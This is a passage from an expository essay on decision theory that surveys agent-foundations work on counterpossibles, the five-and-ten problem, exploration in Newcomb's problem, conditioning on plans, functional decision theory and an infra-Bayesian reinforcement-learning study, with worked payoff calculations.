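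They admit that they cheated slightly by having the agent take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. An agent could instead look for any proof about the consequences of both acts and take whichever act the proof shows to be better. Its choice would then depend on the order in which it searches.

### Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts

When a deterministic program rejects an act, supposing that it performs the act is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 3. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein point out that some counterpossibles make intuitive sense. For example, we can describe how internet encryption would fail if certain hard computational problems turned out to be easy, and the description would still seem right after someone proved that they are hard.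 Formal logic doesn't support this intuition, because every conclusion follows equally well from a false premise.

Soares and Fallenstein's test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT treats the other program's act as fixed, so it recommends defecting, which brings 1 more either way. But the two programs cannot act differently, so Soares and Fallenstein want each program's decision to depend on what would happen if the shared algorithm produced a different output. This is a central idea of updateless decision theory (UDT), which they try to formalise in two ways.

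One attempted solution is to add a node for the algorithm to a causal graph, with arrows to both players' acts. The agent sets this node to "cooperate" and then to "defect", follows the arrows each time, and finds that cooperating gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1.

This works only if somebody has already drawn the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for drawing it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another program, even if that program used a different language or disguised the algorithm. The agent would also have to find algorithms that are not exact copies of its own. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but only if the graph shows that the opponent's act depends partly on the agent's algorithm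 and partly on chance. It is also unclear how changing one algorithm's output should affect others that are merely correlated with it, such as a program that relies on a rough model of the agent.

The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The environment is a program that contains the agent, so a proof about the environment takes account of the agent wherever it appears. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether it can prove that some act leads to each one, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to a payoff of 3, but then finds a proof that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2, so it cooperates.

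The procedure also solves the five-and-ten problem. It first searches for a proof that some act brings $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 brings $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If its logic proves no falsehoods, it therefore finds only the proof that taking the $10 brings $10, and it takes the $10.

The procedure can still fail when it gives advice about another program. Suppose a program always chooses Low, and that High, Medium and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that the program never chooses Medium, so it can also prove that the program gets 3 if it chooses Medium. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it names Medium as the best act. This is the same mistake as in the $10 bill example, except that it makes an act look too good instead of too bad.

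Soares and Fallenstein explain why the procedure avoids this mistake about itself. If it could prove that it would never perform some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome. It would then have to perform either that act, which contradicts the first proof, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the procedure gets the best outcome or there is no act that it can prove it will reject. In the second case, all its options remain open, much as Levi's weak thesis requires.

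The procedure defines good choice but is not a practical method, because no ordinary computer can always determine whether a proof exists. A more serious limitation is that it requires a proof of the outcome, and if the environment involves chance, there may be no act that provably leads to any particular result. The procedure would then have to calculate expected utility conditional on the algorithm's output, and every output but the actual one has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether a satisfactory general method for such cases exists.

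### Acting at random now and then

An agent can keep the probability of every act above zero by occasionally choosing at random, which machine learning researchers call exploration. This works well for the two bills. An agent that wrongly believes the $10 bill is worthless, but takes it one time in a hundred anyway, will get $10 and correct the belief. If it keeps exploring at the same rate, it will then take the $5 bill one time in a hundred, which costs it an average of five cents a round.

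In Newcomb's problem, exploration can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose that an agent is disposed to take both boxes, but tosses a private coin weighted so that it takes only one box in 1 per cent of rounds. The predictor can detect the agent's disposition perfectly but cannot foresee the coin, and for simplicity it does not penalise randomising. Another agent is disposed to take one box and takes both 1 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, they can expect the following:

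| Disposition | What the agent takes | Rounds | Opaque box | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | Both boxes | 9,900 | Empty | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | One box | 100 | Empty | $0 |
| One-boxing | One box | 9,900 | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxing | Both boxes | 100 | Full | $1,001,000 |

For the agent disposed to two-box, P(F1|C1) now has a value, 0/0.01 = 0. In its records, one-boxing pays nothing, but this holds only for an agent that is disposed to take both boxes and takes one by accident. Agents disposed to take one box average $1,000,010 a round, compared with $990 for the two-boxer.

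The forecasts about the two-boxer are right in 99 per cent of rounds, but wrong in every round in which it takes one box. As in Levi's objection of 1975, a high overall success rate hides a low conditional accuracy. This happens here because the coin makes the act independent of everything the predictor examined.

The one-boxer's records also show that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If it becomes disposed to two-box because of them, the predictor will notice and start leaving the box empty. Its income will then fall to the two-boxer's level, even though its records were accurate about each act. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind by James Bell and three co-authors. Where rewards depend on an agent's policy, an agent that learns the value of each act from experience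 can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which may not be the best one.

A causalist may think that the agents have learned the right lesson, because the coin acted as an intervention and the difference of $1,000 is what CDT predicted. An evidentialist can reply that the 100 accidental choices are weak evidence about the choices an agent makes by deliberating. If the predictor could foresee the coin, the two-boxer would find $1,000,000 in each of those 100 rounds and learn the opposite lesson. To find out what one-boxers get from a predictor that cannot foresee the coin, the agent would have to randomise its disposition before the predictor examined it, rather than its act afterwards.

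### Should EDT and CDT agree?

Abram Demski used exploration to argue that a rational follower of CDT should have the same expectations as a follower of EDT. His *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) starts from the principle that supposing something true should lead to true conclusions. If an agent keeps performing an act and the results keep differing from what it expected of that act, it should correct its expectations.

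Demski's example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying. Whichever side the agent picks, it gets 0, though the other side would have won 1 against the same reply. A CDT agent that cannot predict its own move gives each side an expected value of 1/2, so it would turn down an offer of 1/4 not to play and keep getting 0. An EDT agent expects 0 from either side and takes the 1/4. (Demski's post says it is the EDT agent that chases the 1/2, which must be a slip.) After enough rounds, anyone could correct the 1/2 to 0, but EDT gives 0 from the start.

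The same principle favours one-boxing if the predictor can foresee how the exploring two-boxer's coin will land. Since the box is full in 1 per cent of rounds, CDT values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. But the agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it takes one box and $1,000 whenever it takes two, so Demski would have it revise both values. A causalist could object that CDT's figures estimate what each act would bring about, given what is probably in the box, and were never meant to forecast what the agent would find after each choice. If Demski's principle requires them to be forecasts too, it assumes much of what the evidentialist wanted to prove.

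Demski acknowledges as a "major caveat" that his argument covers only acts that the agent continues to perform. If the agent never performs an act, no result can contradict its beliefs about that act, and nobody can win a bet against those beliefs.

Demski later abandoned this approach in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, partly because all his arguments seemed to require acts to have non-zero probability, which exploration cannot always guarantee. If the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect, no agent ever sees a full box and then takes both, even by accident. An agent's initial beliefs about that act therefore determine what it does, and experience cannot correct them. Demski suggests that the agent could instead simulate its own response to a full box. If it found that it would take both, it could observe that the real box is empty in such rounds. He had not managed to turn this idea into a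 working algorithm.

### Conditioning on a plan

In *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant (2017) proposes conditioning on a plan of the form "if I observe O1, I do A1". This would let an agent assess its response to an observation without assuming it has made that observation. But such a plan is not an ordinary event with a probability, so Garrabrant has to define what conditioning on it means.

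He looks for the distribution that makes A1 certain given O1 and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. This measure depends on which distribution one takes the average over. In one direction it also becomes infinite when an event that was possible gets probability zero, so one has to approach that case as a limit. Garrabrant therefore ends up with three definitions, which give two different answers in a simple example with two observations and two acts:

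| | Original | Two of the definitions | Garrabrant's preferred definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 and A1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| O1 and A2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| O2 and A1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| O2 and A2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

In the third column, the probability of observing O1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Garrabrant prefers the last column, which keeps it at 1/2, because deciding how to respond to an observation should not change the chance of making it. With transparent boxes, however, whether the agent sees a full box does depend on how it would respond to one. He suggests conditioning on every copy of the agent following the same plan, including the copy in the predictor's model, but is dissatisfied with this because the agent would need to know where all its copies are.

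The preferred definition also gives an agent no way to value an act it is certain to reject. If the original table assigns zero probability to the combination of O1 and A1, the definition can still move probability there. But neither the original distribution nor the definition provides any information about how good the results of that combination would be.

### Varying the output of the decision procedure

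Functional decision theory (FDT), a logical decision theory, avoids dividing by zero by using interventions, as CDT can. A follower of FDT imagines changing the output of the mathematical function that her decision procedure computes, along with everything that depends on that output, rather than changing only her physical act.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add 6,288 and 1,048, both should show 7,336, although neither influences the other. Someone who imagined a different sum would have to imagine it on both displays. But if both calculators happen to be pink, imagining one green gives no reason to imagine the other green.

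On this account, an accurate predictor has a model of the chooser that computes the same function as she does. With an accuracy of 0.99, setting the function's output to "one box" gives an expected payoff of $990,000, and setting it to "two boxes" gives $11,000. She can do both calculations even if she is practically certain that she will take one box. She also isn't tempted to take both boxes on the grounds that the million is almost certainly there, because when she imagines taking both, she also imagines that the predictor forecast that choice.

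EDT gives the same figures as FDT, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. A lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so FDT keeps the chance of cancer the same for both acts and recommends smoking, as CDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating the lesion differently from Newcomb's Problem. They argue that a follower of CDT would gladly commit to taking one box before the forecast, but would never commit to not smoking, because doing so would not make the lesion any less likely.

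The joint distribution does not contain the information needed to make this distinction. If the predictor only checks whether the chooser is cautious or bold, it seems more like the lesion than a second calculator, and FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. If it simulates her reasoning, FDT recommends taking one, even if the four probabilities are the same.

To apply FDT, an agent has to know what else would change if its procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical statement and shows what would follow if it were true, such as how probable one mathematical conjecture would be if another were false. They concede that nobody knows how to define this operation, so they assume the agent starts with a graph of the relevant logical dependencies. This graph resembles Soares and Fallenstein's and leaves the same question open.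 CDT also needs a graph, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. No comparable method exists for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

An agent cannot avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. The agent would still have to suppose that the predictor forecasts as if that function behaved like the substitute.

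Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow from unproved conjectures, some of which must be impossible, and people often have a fair idea of how their choices relate to others' predictions of them. An agent that only wants to know how a forecast of its own act would change also doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions. This reply works well for Newcomb's problem, which specifies how closely the forecast matches the choice. It is less helpful if the predictor has modelled a similar person or a simplified version of the agent, because FDT does not specify how much of the forecast should then vary with the agent's output.

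### Scoring policies directly

Aryal and colleagues give their agent a formula for how the forecast depends on its policy. The agent is infra-Bayesian, meaning that when it has no basis for choosing a single probability distribution, it considers a set of them and values each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set. For example, if one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent plays the second because that machine's worst case is better.

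In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. If the predictor's accuracy is r, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r).

The expected payoff is $10 times this probability, plus $1 × (1 − p) from the transparent box. Aryal and colleagues treat cases in which the forecast and the act disagree as possible and include them in the payoff table, at $0 if the agent takes one box and $11 if it takes two.

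If r is 0.9, always taking one box has an expected payoff of $9, always taking both has $2, and tossing a fair coin has $5.50. The calculation never divides by the probability of C1, so the agent can value a policy it will never adopt. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. At exactly 0.55, every policy has an expected payoff of $5.50.

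The worst-case rule appears to make no difference here, because the agent knows the payoffs and the forecast's accuracy from the start and so has only one distribution to consider for each policy. The causalist amendment that also judged acts by their lowest expected value led to two-boxing because it held the forecast fixed. Aryal and colleagues' agent takes one box because its formula for the forecast contains p.

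They say their agent chooses correctly for the right reason, whereas EDT makes the same choice without representing the causal structure accurately. Their simulations cannot establish this difference. The agent did not discover how the forecast depends on its policy, because the programmers gave it the formula. A follower of EDT who knew the payoffs and the forecast's accuracy would also calculate $9 and $2.
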